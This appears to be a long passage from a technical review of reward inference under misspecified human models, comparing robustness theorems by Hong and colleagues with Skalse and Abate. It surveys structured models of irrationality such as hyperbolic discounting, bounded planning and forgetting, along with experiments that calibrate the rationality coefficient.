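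At γ = 0.95, however, the detour is worth 2 with the first reward function and −2 with the second. If 0.95 is the discount factor the person would endorse on reflection, the two reward functions imply opposite choices and are a distance of 1 apart. An observer who assumes 0.95 sees the same behaviour in both cases and must give the same answer. Any answer is at least 0.5 from one of the two reward functions, because its distances from them add up to at least 1. Here the observer infers that the person is indifferent, which is 0.5 from each.

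The two reward functions can still give opposite advice when the error in γ is smaller. Suppose the person plans with γ = 0.949 and the cost of reaching the stop is 37.96 instead of 36. The person is still indifferent, but at γ = 0.95 the detour is worth 0.04 under one reward function and −0.04 under the other.

The ferry from the previous section shows the same problem with the map. One traveller gets 5 for reaching the island, and another gets 20 for being turned back by bad weather. Both believe the ferry turns back on 20% of trips, so both value boarding at 4. If the true figure is 10%, boarding is worth 4.5 to the first traveller and 2 to the second. If staying in the harbour is worth 3, only the first should board. But an observer who assumes both know the true figure will infer the same preferences for both.

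### Why the two papers disagree

The halfway stop also shows how the two sets of theorems are related. Suppose the observer knows the reward function except for a multiplier θ between −1 and 1. A θ of 1 gives the first version of the trip, and −1 gives the reversed one. The true θ is 1. In both rows below, the observer assumes γ = 0.95 and infers θ = 0.

| Person's γ | KL divergence | 2/c | Bound on squared error | Actual squared error | STARC distance | Loss if a helper tosses a coin |
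|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.949 | 0.0002 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The model's error is about two thousand times smaller in the second row than in the first, but the reward error is the same. The bound from the short argument holds in both rows. It does not help in the second because c has shrunk as fast as the KL divergence. A bound proportional to the KL divergence is reassuring only if c stays well above zero as the model improves.

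Hong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a unique reward function fits the data best under the agent's true policy. The person here behaves the same way for every θ, so even an observer who knew the right γ could not infer θ. Hong and colleagues call their assumption "rather strong" and say they make it because ambiguity is a separate subject. Skalse and Abate reply that most real cases violate it. They also call strong log-concavity an opaque condition and point out that Hong and colleagues leave open whether one should expect it to hold. The example supports their criticism, since ambiguity and sensitivity to a wrong model are closely connected. When behaviour barely depends on some part of the reward function, a small error in the model can greatly change the estimate of that part.

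The last column of the table supports the optimists, since the helper's loss falls from 1 to 0.02, in proportion to the error in γ. The STARC distance stays at 0.5 because it measures the loss as a share of what is at stake, and the stakes have fallen too. To keep the stakes at 2, the cost and the benefit would have to be fifty times larger, around 1,900 and 2,000. The worst cases for a small error in γ therefore involve large costs and benefits that come at different times and almost cancel out. This situation is special but plausible, since people weigh an unpleasant hour at the dentist against years of healthier teeth.

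The papers' results also differ in scope. Skalse and Abate's guarantee must hold for every reward function an agent could have, so one bad pair is enough to break it. They say that a model might fail their test even though it works for most reward functions, and that excluding the bad pairs might let it pass. The difficulty is excluding those pairs without also excluding the true reward function. Hong and colleagues' bound concerns only the agent's actual reward function and averages over the states the agent visits, which is closer to what an observer of a particular person needs.

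The simple distance used by Hong and colleagues also has some merit. A STARC distance applies to one environment and one discount factor, but people often want to use an inferred reward function somewhere new. Hong and colleagues argue that nobody can bound the loss in an unknown environment, since some environments magnify any small disagreement between two reward functions. They therefore compare the reward functions directly, which makes most sense when θ has a fixed scale and a plain meaning, such as the position of a landing pad.

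Hong and colleagues mention a precedent for this disagreement in Bayesian statistics. Owhadi and colleagues showed in 2015 that two similar models could lead to opposite conclusions, and in 2020 Sprungk proved that inference was stable under a different measure of the distance between models. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites Hong and colleagues, along with Skalse and Abate, as evidence that reward inference can be very brittle. This fairly describes Hong and colleagues' first theorem but not their conclusion.

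### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several later papers state more precisely when the error is small. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the maximum causal entropy model with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They weight the error in each direction by the curvature in that direction, so an error that hardly affects behaviour counts for little. In the second row of the table above, for example, the squared error of 1 would count as about 0.0004. They prove that this weighted error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, even when the model is wrong. But they measure the error from the best-fitting reward function, which need not be the agent's own. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* has a similar limitation, because its error bounds cover estimation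 and approximation but assume the behavioural model is right.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains a result closer to what Hong and colleagues wanted. If a reward function near the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment the learner uses, then, apart from constant factors, the learner's regret is at most the demonstrator's own regret plus a sampling error that shrinks with more data. A helper using the inferred reward function therefore does about as well as the person it learned from. If only the value of β is wrong, the extra regret grows with the square of the relative error, so a 10% error adds a twenty-fifth as much regret as a 50% error.

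The conditions are strict, however. With β = 1, features no larger than 1 and tasks of ten steps, the two reward functions must be within about 0.009 of each other, at least in the directions that behaviour can reveal. The same reward function must also explain the behaviour everywhere. The short-sighted agent from the earlier calculations fails this condition, because the value that fitted its choices at a delay of four steps did not fit them at a delay of one. The paper also proves that a new environment may introduce further error, from parts of the reward function that none of the observed environments reveal. Demonstrations in more varied environments can reduce this error, but more demonstrations in the same environments do not.

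*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the damage from a wrong map when the learner uses comparisons and cannot see the whole state. The part of the bound that comes from wrong beliefs about the hidden state shrinks with the square root of the average error in those beliefs, so making the beliefs a hundred times more accurate makes this part only ten times smaller. The improvement is slow but guaranteed, and Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that such a guarantee is impossible without further assumptions.

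Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the error by what the observer intends to do with the reward function. Their method keeps every reward function consistent with the evidence and chooses the action with the smallest worst-case loss. It also reports that loss, so the observer can judge whether it is acceptable. The evidence can be as weak as knowing that the agent's policy loses at most t compared with the best one, which does not require a model of how the agent makes mistakes.

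In 94% of its choices, the short-sighted agent took an immediate reward of 1 over a later reward with a present value of 4.07, and a helper who relied on the Boltzmann estimate lost 3.07 on every choice. Suppose the observer instead assumes only that the agent loses at most t = 3 per choice on average and that the later reward is not harmful. The later reward's present value could then be anywhere from 0 to 4.19. The cautious policy is to choose the later reward 76% of the time, which keeps the expected loss to at most 0.76 per choice. This guarantee holds only if t is large enough. If the observer had set t at 1, the true value would have been outside the range, and the helper would have expected to lose at most 0.52 per choice but actually lost about 1.5.

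## Models that give irrationality a structure

An observer can model how people err instead of using a cautious policy to limit the harm of not knowing. A structured model of irrationality keeps the reward function and adds a mechanism, such as impatience, a false belief or a poor memory, that makes some mistakes more likely than others that lose the same amount of reward. Each mechanism adds at least one unknown to the likelihood, and the observer fits these unknowns together with the reward function. Like Boltzmann rationality, each mechanism is a normative assumption.

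### Changing how the agent computes value

Planning algorithms usually find Q-values by working backwards from later rewards. The value V(s) of a state is the highest Q-value available there, and the algorithm repeats a calculation called the Bellman update until the values stop changing:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′) [ R + γV(s′) ]

P(s′) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and R is the reward for that step. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a range of biases as changes to one part of this calculation:

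| Bias | What changes in the update |
|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | γ is smaller, or the agent stops after h rounds of updating |
| Extremal bias | R + γV(s′) becomes the larger of R and (1 − λ)R + λV(s′) |
| Optimism | P(s′) becomes proportional to P(s′) · exp(ω[R + γV(s′)]) |
| Illusion of control | P(s′) becomes proportional to P(s′)ⁿ |
| Loss aversion | R becomes log(1 + R) for a gain, and −c · log(1 + size of loss) for a loss |
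| Hyperbolic discounting | R + γV(s′) becomes (R + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′)) |

An observer can put the resulting Q-values into the usual softmax. The likelihood then has the same form as before, with one added parameter for the strength of the bias.

The two kinds of short-sightedness differ in how a reward's influence on the agent changes with delay. With a smaller γ, the influence falls gradually as the delay grows. An agent that stops planning after h rounds ignores any reward more than h steps ahead, so the influence drops to zero beyond that point. An observer therefore can't learn from the agent's behaviour how much it values those rewards, even with exactly the right model.

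Extremal bias represents people's tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and neglect how long it lasted. Suppose one afternoon offers three hours worth 3 each, and another offers two empty hours followed by one worth 4. The totals are 9 and 4, but an agent with λ = 1 compares only the peaks, 3 and 4, and chooses the second afternoon. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the agent values that last hour more than all three hours of the first afternoon combined. Adding a fourth hour worth 3 to the first afternoon would help distinguish the two models, since it should make a noisy but unbiased agent more likely to choose that afternoon but shouldn't change the extremal agent's choice. The extremal model can also mislead, because some people, on reflection, do care most about peak moments, and an observer who treats this as a bias will "correct" something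 they value.

An optimist overrates the chance of good outcomes. The ferry turns back on 20% of trips, and the reward is 5 for reaching the island and 0 for being turned back. With ω = 0.5, an optimist acts as if the ferry turned back on only 2% of trips, and values boarding at 4.9 instead of 4. If staying in the harbour is worth 4.5, the optimist usually boards, while a Boltzmann-rational agent boards less than half the time at any positive β.

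A simple false belief about the ferry would have the same effect, but unlike optimism, it wouldn't change with the size of the prize. The optimist's imagined chance of turning back falls from 13% when the island is worth 1 to 0.2% when it is worth 10. An observer who uses this model can still go wrong by missing something the traveller knows. If the traveller has read today's forecast and the observer hasn't, boarding confidently will look like optimism.

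Loss aversion is the only model in the table that describes attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent with c = 2 is offered an even chance of winning 20 or losing 10. The bet gains 5 on average, but the agent usually declines because it feels the win as 3.04 and the loss as −4.80. Noise alone cannot make an agent usually decline this bet at any positive β. Choices about bets with known sums of money therefore reveal the shape of the loss-aversion curve, but not whether it is a bias or a preference. As Chan and colleagues point out, this agent behaves exactly like an unbiased one whose reward function already includes the curve.

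Identifying the right type of bias may matter more than estimating its strength precisely. In simulations, Chan and colleagues often inferred rewards better when they assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength than when they assumed Boltzmann rationality.

The update in the last row of the table gives a hyperbolic curve without the preference reversals for which hyperbolic discounting is best known, which limits its use for modeling temptation. Under that update, a reward R that arrives after d steps is worth R/(1 + kdR), which equals 1/(1/R + kd). Postponing two rewards by the same number of steps adds the same amount to both denominators, so it never changes which one the agent prefers.

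### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses hyperbolic discounting, which can make an agent change its mind. A reward of size R after d steps is worth R/(1 + kd). With k = 1 and delays in days, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 to it now. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth $3.44 and $3.23. When day 30 arrives, the agent switches to the $100.

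To plan a sequence of actions, the agent has to predict what it will do later. The model is:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a, d))

Q(s, a, d) = R(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected value of Q(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here d is how far in the future the agent imagines the step to be, so d = 0 when it acts. The agent also predicts its own next action, a′. A naive agent predicts with P(a′ | s′, d + 1), as if its future self will weigh rewards as it does today. A sophisticated agent predicts with P(a′ | s′, 0), which is how it will actually choose when it reaches that step.

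Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid of streets containing a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the start, and the shortest way to the café passes D2. Suppose that donuts are worth 5, the café is worth 12 and k = 1:

| Plan, seen from the start | Steps | Discounted worth |
|---|---|---|
| Donuts at D1 | 3 | 1.25 |
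| Donuts at D2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Café, past D2 | 6 | 1.71 |
| Café, by a longer way that avoids D2 | 8 | 1.33 |

The naive walker sets off for the café by the short route past D2. At the door of D2, donuts are worth 5 and the café, still two steps away, is worth only 4, so the walker goes in. The sophisticated walker foresees that the short route would end at D2, with a worth of 1.00, so the best remaining plan is the longer way to the café.

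The naive walker's route is a mistake whatever the walker wants, because someone who wanted donuts should have gone to D1 and someone who wanted the café should have kept walking. An observer who allows only random noise has to conclude that the walker's choices were very noisy. If the observer instead uses the naive model and assumes very little noise, the café must be worth at least 8.75 for the walker to pass up D1, and less than 15 for the walker to give in at D2. This single trip to a donut shop therefore implies that the café is worth between 1.75 and 3 times as much as the donuts.

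The model also allows the agent to be uncertain about the true state. The agent has a belief about the state, updates it by Bayes' rule as it sees more, and averages its Q-values over the possibilities. For example, a walker who takes the longer way to the café may have been heading for the noodle shop, not knowing it was closed, and then settled for the café.

The observer must now infer the agent's rewards, its beliefs, its type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting), k and β. Evans and colleagues gave each unknown a uniform prior within limits, wrote the agent as a short program, and computed the probability of every combination of values on a grid.

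They compared the results with human judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people rated four explanations for a new walk, having already seen the walker go to the café twice and knowing that the walker had accurate information. The participants rated giving in to temptation highest when the walker ended up at D2, and avoiding temptation highest when the walker took the longer way.

In the second experiment, 31 people explained the naive walk in their own words and 40 explained the sophisticated one. Each person saw only one walk, with no earlier trips and no assurance that the walker knew the town. False beliefs and simple preferences now did better than temptation, both with people and in the model, and the three most plausible explanations for each walk were the same for both. Temptation did worse in the model because it works only when the rewards fall within a narrow range,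 as the limits of 8.75 and 15 illustrate, and Bayesian inference penalises explanations that work for only a few settings.

The third experiment showed 50 people three trips in which the walker ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer way. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as noise. Of the participants, 54% (±7 points) thought the walker preferred the café. This rules out a strong human preference for the frequency-based answer, but it is also consistent with random guessing.

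All three experiments measure agreement with human observers, who might share the model's errors. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for other ways to judge such algorithms.

### One walk, opposite preferences

The walk past D1 to D2 shows how much depends on the choice of structure. One observer assumes that the walker knows the town but may be naive about temptation. Another assumes that the walker resists temptation but may not know every shop. Both see the same walk:

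| | Naive about temptation | Unaware of D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of donuts | 5 | 10 |
| Worth of the café | 12 | 4 |
| Predicted walk | Past D1, into D2 | Past D1, into D2 |
| Preferred meal | Café | Donuts |
| Useful help | Suggest the way that avoids D2 | Point out that D1 is closer |

With little noise, both accounts give the walk a probability close to 1, so which one the observer favors depends almost entirely on their prior. If the first account is true, a helper who believes the second will send the walker to D1, for a meal worth 5 instead of 12. Watching the same walk again would not help the observer tell the accounts apart, unless the walker had discovered D1 by then.

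Telling the walker about D1 would distinguish the two models. A walker who wanted donuts would go there next time, while the naive walker would pass it again, still expecting to reach the café. Steinhardt and Evans's warning against judging a model by its accuracy applies here too, since the two structured models are equally accurate but disagree completely about what the walker wants. A model that includes temptation can also treat someone's real love of donuts as weakness of will, an error that a plain noise model does not make.

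### Agents that plan only so far

People often make mistakes because a problem is hard, even when they know what they want. Boltzmann rationality can't account for these mistakes. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give the example of an agent choosing between two stars in a maze. The agent goes to the orange star when both are easy to find. In a second maze, where the orange star is harder to find, it goes to the blue one. The rewards and the lengths of the best routes are the same in both mazes, so the Q-values can't explain the change.

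*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a while and then carries out the partial plan it has found. The agent gives up each search after examining a random number of states, which averages 38 with the paper's usual settings. The search is also noisy, and the agent is more likely to explore a state if the path cost so far plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance is low. If the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, the agent searches again from where it is.

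The randomness is therefore in the planning, and the agent follows each plan exactly. To compute the likelihood, the observer adds up all the plans that could have produced the actions:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × Σ over plans of P(plans | goal) × P(actions | plans)

There are far too many plans to list, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a particle filter. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and extends a plan only when the agent has acted past the end of it. Guesses that match the agent's next action gain weight, and the observer replaces those that don't with copies or variations of better ones.

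This can explain plans that fail permanently. In one of their mazes, each key opens one door and then disappears. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its only key on the first door, which brings it closer to the gem, but then gets stuck because it needed two more keys. The failed attempt still shows which gem the agent wanted.

Eight people watched ten such runs, six of them clumsy or unsuccessful, and judged the agent's goal every six steps. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the planning model's and at 0.51 with a Boltzmann model's. In one run, the agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed. People's and the planning model's judgements of its goal changed quickly, but the Boltzmann model's did not, because it treats backtracking as ordinary noise. This was a pilot study, and the Boltzmann model's β was fixed at 1, so a better value might have closed some of the gap.

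The observer also has to guess how the agent searches, which adds another source of error. In one task, agents stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Three-quarters of the way through, the method identified the right word 87% of the time when it assumed the right rule for estimating distance. When the agents used a cruder rule, accuracy fell to 43%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the agents behaving more randomly, which makes their behaviour harder for any observer to interpret. With data from five people, whose planning method was unknown, accuracy was 73% on the blocks task and 79% on the keys and gems task.

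Jacob and colleagues treat the amount of thinking as the main unknown. If b is the agent's budget, such as the number of steps it looks ahead, the likelihood is an average over budgets:

P(a | s) = Σ over b of P(b) × P(a | s, reward, b)

The observer fits the reward function and the distribution of budgets together, which would normally require a separate planning run for each budget. Jacob and colleagues use algorithms that improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point, so one run with the largest budget also gives the answers for all the smaller ones.

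They first tested this on artificial agents with budgets from 1 to 20, in mazes with five exits. Their method predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, whereas the fitted β was about the same for all the agents. The agents followed the model that the method assumed, so these results mainly show that the fitting works. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining prediction errors came entirely from wrong estimates of the rewards, so the method could correctly estimate how far an agent looked ahead and still infer the wrong goal.

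The gain in accuracy nearly disappeared with human data. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time when fitted by player skill, against 83.9% for Boltzmann. When fitted by difficulty, it did slightly worse than Boltzmann, at 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess it predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% or less for the best earlier way of fitting differences between players.

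The budgets were more informative, because they rose with a chess player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move, as a measure of thinking should. But every player in the data had the same known goal, to win, so the result concerns ability and does not test goal inference.

To distinguish limited planning from plain noise, an observer needs to see choices with the same rewards but different difficulty, or the same choice made with more time to think. Without these comparisons, the observer can mistake the effect of a limited planning budget for a preference. If an agent goes to a blue star instead of an orange one, it may prefer blue, or it may have failed to find the orange star.

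Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, separate choosing a plan from carrying it out. Someone may decide sensibly to put a mug on a coaster and then move it there with a shaky hand. A single β has to average the two. Zandonati and colleagues use one β for the choice of strategy and another for the movement, and each follows its own Boltzmann distribution:

P(movement | plan) ∝ q(movement) × exp(−β₁ × cost of the movement)

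P(plan) ∝ exp(−β₂F), where F = −(1/β₁) log Z

Here q is how often the planner proposes that movement for that plan, and movements that fail have zero probability. Z is the average of the exponential in the first formula over the proposed movements, counting failures as zero. F is low when a plan has many low-cost ways to succeed. With β₁ = 1, a plan that has a cost of 1 but works in only 1% of attempts has an F of 5.6, while a plan that always works at a cost of 2 has an F of 2. People who prefer reliable plans will choose the second, which would count as a mistake in a model based only on the lowest-cost movement.

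The two coefficients affect behaviour differently, because clumsiness changes the path a person takes within a plan and poor judgement changes which plan they choose. The observer can still mistake a sensible detour for a subgoal if the planner's list of alternatives includes a shorter route that the person could not use. In tests on a real robot arm, the full system succeeded more often than systems that asked a vision-language model to plan, by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 points after three. Those systems had neither the two coefficients nor any check of the demonstration against a planner, so the gain can't be attributed to the two coefficients alone.

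### Agents that forget

An agent may plan well with the information in its head and still act badly because that information has faded. The earlier example of someone who keeps forgetting passwords, and so seems to enjoy resetting them, is of this kind. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model an agent that remembers a corrupted version of what it has seen. At each step, a rule with a forgetting rate θ updates the memory. The agent works out what is probably true from whatever remains, and chooses by a softmax over its Q-values for that belief:

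memory now ~ f(memory before, new observation, last action; θ)

P(a | memory) ∝ exp(β Q(belief from memory, a; θ))

The Q-values depend on θ because the agent has learned to account for its own forgetting. Zhu and colleagues tested this in a T-shaped maze, where the agent sees an object in a room at the bottom and has to go to the matching arm at the top. At each step, the agent forgets each remembered sighting with probability θ. With θ = 0, it looks at the object briefly and goes straight to the correct arm. With θ = 0.4, a single sighting has a 22% chance of lasting three steps, and the agent stays to look several times. With θ = 0.7, it goes up, forgets, and comes back to check. With θ = 1, it guesses without looking.

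An observer who assumed full knowledge and plain noise would interpret the third case as aimless wandering or a liking for the room. The memory model instead predicts that the returns will become more common the longer it has been since the last look, and that a written reminder will stop them.

To infer θ, the observer would have to consider every possible history of forgetting, and the number of histories grows very quickly with time, so Zhu and colleagues use nested particle filtering. The outer layer is a set of guesses about θ, and each has an inner layer of guesses about what the agent currently remembers. After every action, the observer updates each imagined memory, works out the belief it implies, and calculates how likely the action was given that belief. Memories that make the action more likely gain weight, and so do the values of θ they belong to.

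In simulations with eleven forgetting rates, the average error in θ fell by 90% within 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100. Some rates, such as 0.4 and 0.6, were hard to tell apart at first because they led to similar actions. Zhu and colleagues also trained a simulated assistant that could remind the agent of what it had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell it where to go. It did not intervene when agents had good memories, reminded the moderately forgetful ones, and gave directions to those that would have immediately forgotten a reminder.

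These results are about inferring forgetting when the goal is known. The observer was given the reward function, the maze and the form of the memory rule, and no people took part. If the reward function were also unknown, the model could misclassify a careful person who likes to double-check as forgetful.

### Mistakes that repeat

All the models so far explain why a particular mistake happens. Another group of models leaves the cause open and changes the assumption about how mistakes relate to one another. These models suit cases like the driver who misread a map once and then took the river road on twenty mornings.

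Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the exponential to whole policies instead of single actions:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of π)

In Laidlaw and Dragan's model, the agent draws one policy from a distribution at the start and keeps it, so it repeats its mistakes. The observer uses the same distribution as a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule as the agent acts. Any realistic task has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train neural networks to approximate both the prior and the update.

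In the driver's case, suppose β = 1, the reward is that of one trip, and each policy always takes the same street. The first trip along the river then favours the view-lover over the bakery-seeker by 2.6 to 1, as before. The next nineteen trips add no evidence, because both kinds of driver would repeat the first, so the odds stay at 2.6 to 1 instead of passing 200 million to 1. Policies that act partly at random would give odds between these two.

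Repeated choices distinguish the two models. With independent noise, bakery-seekers who took the river road today have a 29% chance of taking it tomorrow, like all other bakery-seekers, whereas with fixed policies they are certain to take it again. But a lasting taste for the water also produces repetition, so the observer needs to watch the driver in another town, where the misread map no longer matters and a driver who likes the water should still seek it out. An observer who assumes a fixed policy also risks ignoring good evidence, because if the driver decides afresh each morning, the nineteen extra trips are strong evidence of what the driver wants.

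In *Overcooked*, a cooking game for two players, Laidlaw and Dragan's model predicted people's actions about as well as models trained to imitate human players, while using far less human data. The reward function was the game's score, so the experiment tested prediction and cooperation with a known goal.

Mistakes may also last for a while and then disappear. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* covers an agent whose behaviour converges on a Boltzmann policy as it learns, so its later choices are better evidence of what it wants than its early ones.

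### Options that resemble each other

Noise can also be correlated across options on the same occasion. When the town split the High Street into two identical lanes, the softmax raised that street's combined share from 64% to 78%. This problem is worse for a robot that watches people move, because any arm movement has endless near-copies. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, divide each option's weight by the number of options that resemble it:

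P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward of the option) / Σ similarity between this option and each option, itself included

Similarity is 1 for identical options and close to 0 for very different ones, and it depends on the features that matter for the reward. Each of the two lanes has a total similarity of 2, so each gets half its former weight, and the High Street's share returns to 64%. If the similarity between the lanes were 0.5, the share would be about 57%.

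The correction also changes what an observer infers. Suppose the driver takes the High Street on 64% of mornings, using each lane equally often, and the river road on 29%. At β = 1, an observer who treats the lanes as separate options infers that a lane is better than the river road by only 0.12. With the correction, the observer infers the true difference, 0.81.

A direct test is to add a duplicate option and see whether the combined share of the original and its duplicate rises. In a user study, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues found that their model explained people's choices better than the standard one. It also inferred rewards more accurately in small artificial tasks. But the model depends on a good measure of similarity. If one lane passes a friend's house and the observer's features omit the house, the model will merge two options that the driver considers quite different.

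### Care that varies by feature

A person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping it upright and forget about the laptop nearby. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature of the task its own rationality coefficient:

P(movement) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ )

Here φᵢ measures a feature, such as distance from the laptop, over the whole movement, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating.

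An error in a single β does not change the ranking of policies. When each feature has its own β, behaviour determines only the products βᵢθᵢ, and an error in the βs can change the ranking. Suppose someone cares equally about the laptop and the tilt of the cup, but gives the laptop a tenth as much attention. An observer who assumes one β infers that the tilt matters ten times as much as the laptop. The new model represents this ambiguity, but the demonstrations cannot resolve it, because low attention and low concern produce exactly the same movements.

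The demonstrations do show which features to ask about, because a feature that a person controls carefully varies little from one demonstration to the next. Merker and colleagues simulate people who attend to each feature and people who ignore it, record how much the feature varies in each case, and use Bayes' rule to find the set of features that the real person most probably neglected. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and requests new demonstrations. When it fits the reward weights, it assigns the named feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones. It assigns the other features a low β in the new demonstrations and a high β in the old ones.

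In simulations where the demonstrators followed the same model, this recovered rewards faster than asking about random features. Neglecting a feature did not always make the learned reward worse. When demonstrators ignored the cup's height above the table, the learned reward was already good, because movements that suited the other features tended to suit that one.

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm. The robot either named the neglected feature, showed what it had learned so far, or gave no guidance. On a scale where the full range of rewards is 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and worsened by 0.016 and 0.018 in the other two cases. The robot always named the right feature, and participants knew from the start that all four features mattered. The study therefore did not test whether the method can find the neglected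 feature or whether it can tell neglect from indifference.

Most of the improvement came from the separate coefficients. When Merker and colleagues ignored them and weighted all the demonstrations equally, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When they applied the coefficients in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. But the observer has good reason to assume that the person was attending to a feature only when the robot has named it. If the person nods and carries on as before, an observer using the high β will treat their continued neglect as evidence that they don't care about the laptop.

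## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Researchers can measure the error in an inferred reward function only if they know the true one. Some program a simulated agent with a reward function and a bias, while others give people a score to pursue. The inference model receives only the resulting behaviour, and the researchers compare the reward function it infers with the true one.

### A better model and a smaller error

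In 2022, Hong and colleagues tested their encouraging theorem in three gridworlds of 8 × 4 squares. Reaching the goal is worth 3. A waypoint is worth 1, and an agent that stops there stays for good. In some layouts, the waypoint is much closer and safer to reach than the goal. Lava squares trap the agent and are worth nothing. On 30% of moves, the agent slips in a direction it did not choose. The observer knows all of this except how much the goal is worth, and it picks that number from 64 values between 1 and 4.

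The observer assumes that the agent is noisily optimal, but the agent has one of two biases. A short-sighted agent tends to settle for the waypoint. An unbiased agent would tend to do so only if the goal were worth little more than the waypoint, so this bias should lower the observer's estimate of the goal's value. An agent that underestimates its chance of slipping takes dangerous routes to the goal, which should raise the estimate. Hong and colleagues calculated the agent's long-run behaviour exactly, so none of the error came from a shortage of data.

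As each bias was increased gradually from zero, the error in the inferred reward rose smoothly, but less than proportionally, with the KL divergence between the agent's behaviour and the observer's model. The size of the bias predicted this error less well. For example, a false belief about slipping caused more error in one grid than in the other two, but it also changed the agent's behaviour more in that grid.

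The next test used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer which of 32 horizontal positions the pad occupied. One set of simulated pilots misjudged how far a burst of power would move the craft sideways, and another set had not finished learning to fly. Again, small differences in behaviour were associated with small errors in the inferred reward.

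Finally, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the game and trained one policy to imitate them all. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues started with a near-optimal pilot as the observer's model and gradually mixed in the policy trained on the human players. The closer the model came to the human policy, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

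This is encouraging, but each step towards the right model replaced part of the wrong one with the correct answer, which is unusual. A researcher who improves a model of real people may correct one bias but leave another that had been offsetting it, as McFadden's errors about walking and buses offset each other.

The observer also had only one number to infer in each test, and the agent's behaviour depended heavily on it. In the gridworlds, how much the goal is worth determines whether the agent should risk the longer trip. The observer in the earlier halfway-stop example also had one number to infer, but the person's behaviour did not depend on it at all, and a tiny error in γ was enough to ruin the estimate. Hong and colleagues chose tests in which they expected their theorem's conditions to hold. The results support the theorem under those conditions but don't show how often real problems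 meet them.

### Calibrating β on known rewards

Ghosal and colleagues, also in 2022, asked how much an observer gains by changing only β. In their main test, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid of coloured tiles, and each of the four colours has its own reward. To calibrate β, the observer first watches five demonstrations of each of four known reward functions and finds the β that makes those demonstrations most probable. It then watches five demonstrations of an unknown reward function and infers the reward for each colour.

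Ghosal and colleagues compared this observer with one that assumed β = 1 and with one that had the true model of the agent. They scored each by its regret, on a scale where 0 means doing as well as someone who knows the reward function and 1 means doing no better than chance.

When the agent was Boltzmann-rational, calibration estimated β with an average error of about 0.05, and regret was about as low as for an observer who knew β. Assuming β = 1 was much worse when the agent was noisier than β = 1 implies.

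The biased agents are a harder test. Each chose by a softmax with β = 1, but over Q-values distorted by short-sightedness, extremal bias or optimism. An observer who assumed β = 1 therefore had the correct noise level and was wrong only about the Q-values. Even so, using a fitted β instead reduced regret for short-sightedness and extremal bias. For an agent with both biases, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the true model. The margins of error were about 0.1, so the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. In many of the other tests, however, regret was much higher with the fitted β than with the true model, and for optimism fitting β did not help at all.

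Calibration helps because it holds the reward function fixed, so the observer can account for a bias only as noise. Under calibration, the best β for the short-sighted agent in the earlier calculation was 0. An observer who calibrated on that agent would learn nothing from its later choices. This is safer than inferring the wrong reward function, but it leaves the observer with only its prior about what the agent wants.

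The method fails for optimistic agents because how noisy they appear depends on their goal. Ghosal and colleagues calculated the best β separately for each reward function they tested. It hardly varied for short-sighted agents, so a value fitted to four reward functions also suited a fifth, but it varied much more for optimistic agents. Under the most extreme optimism and pessimism the researchers tried, no reward function gave a good fit.

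### A close fit that reveals little

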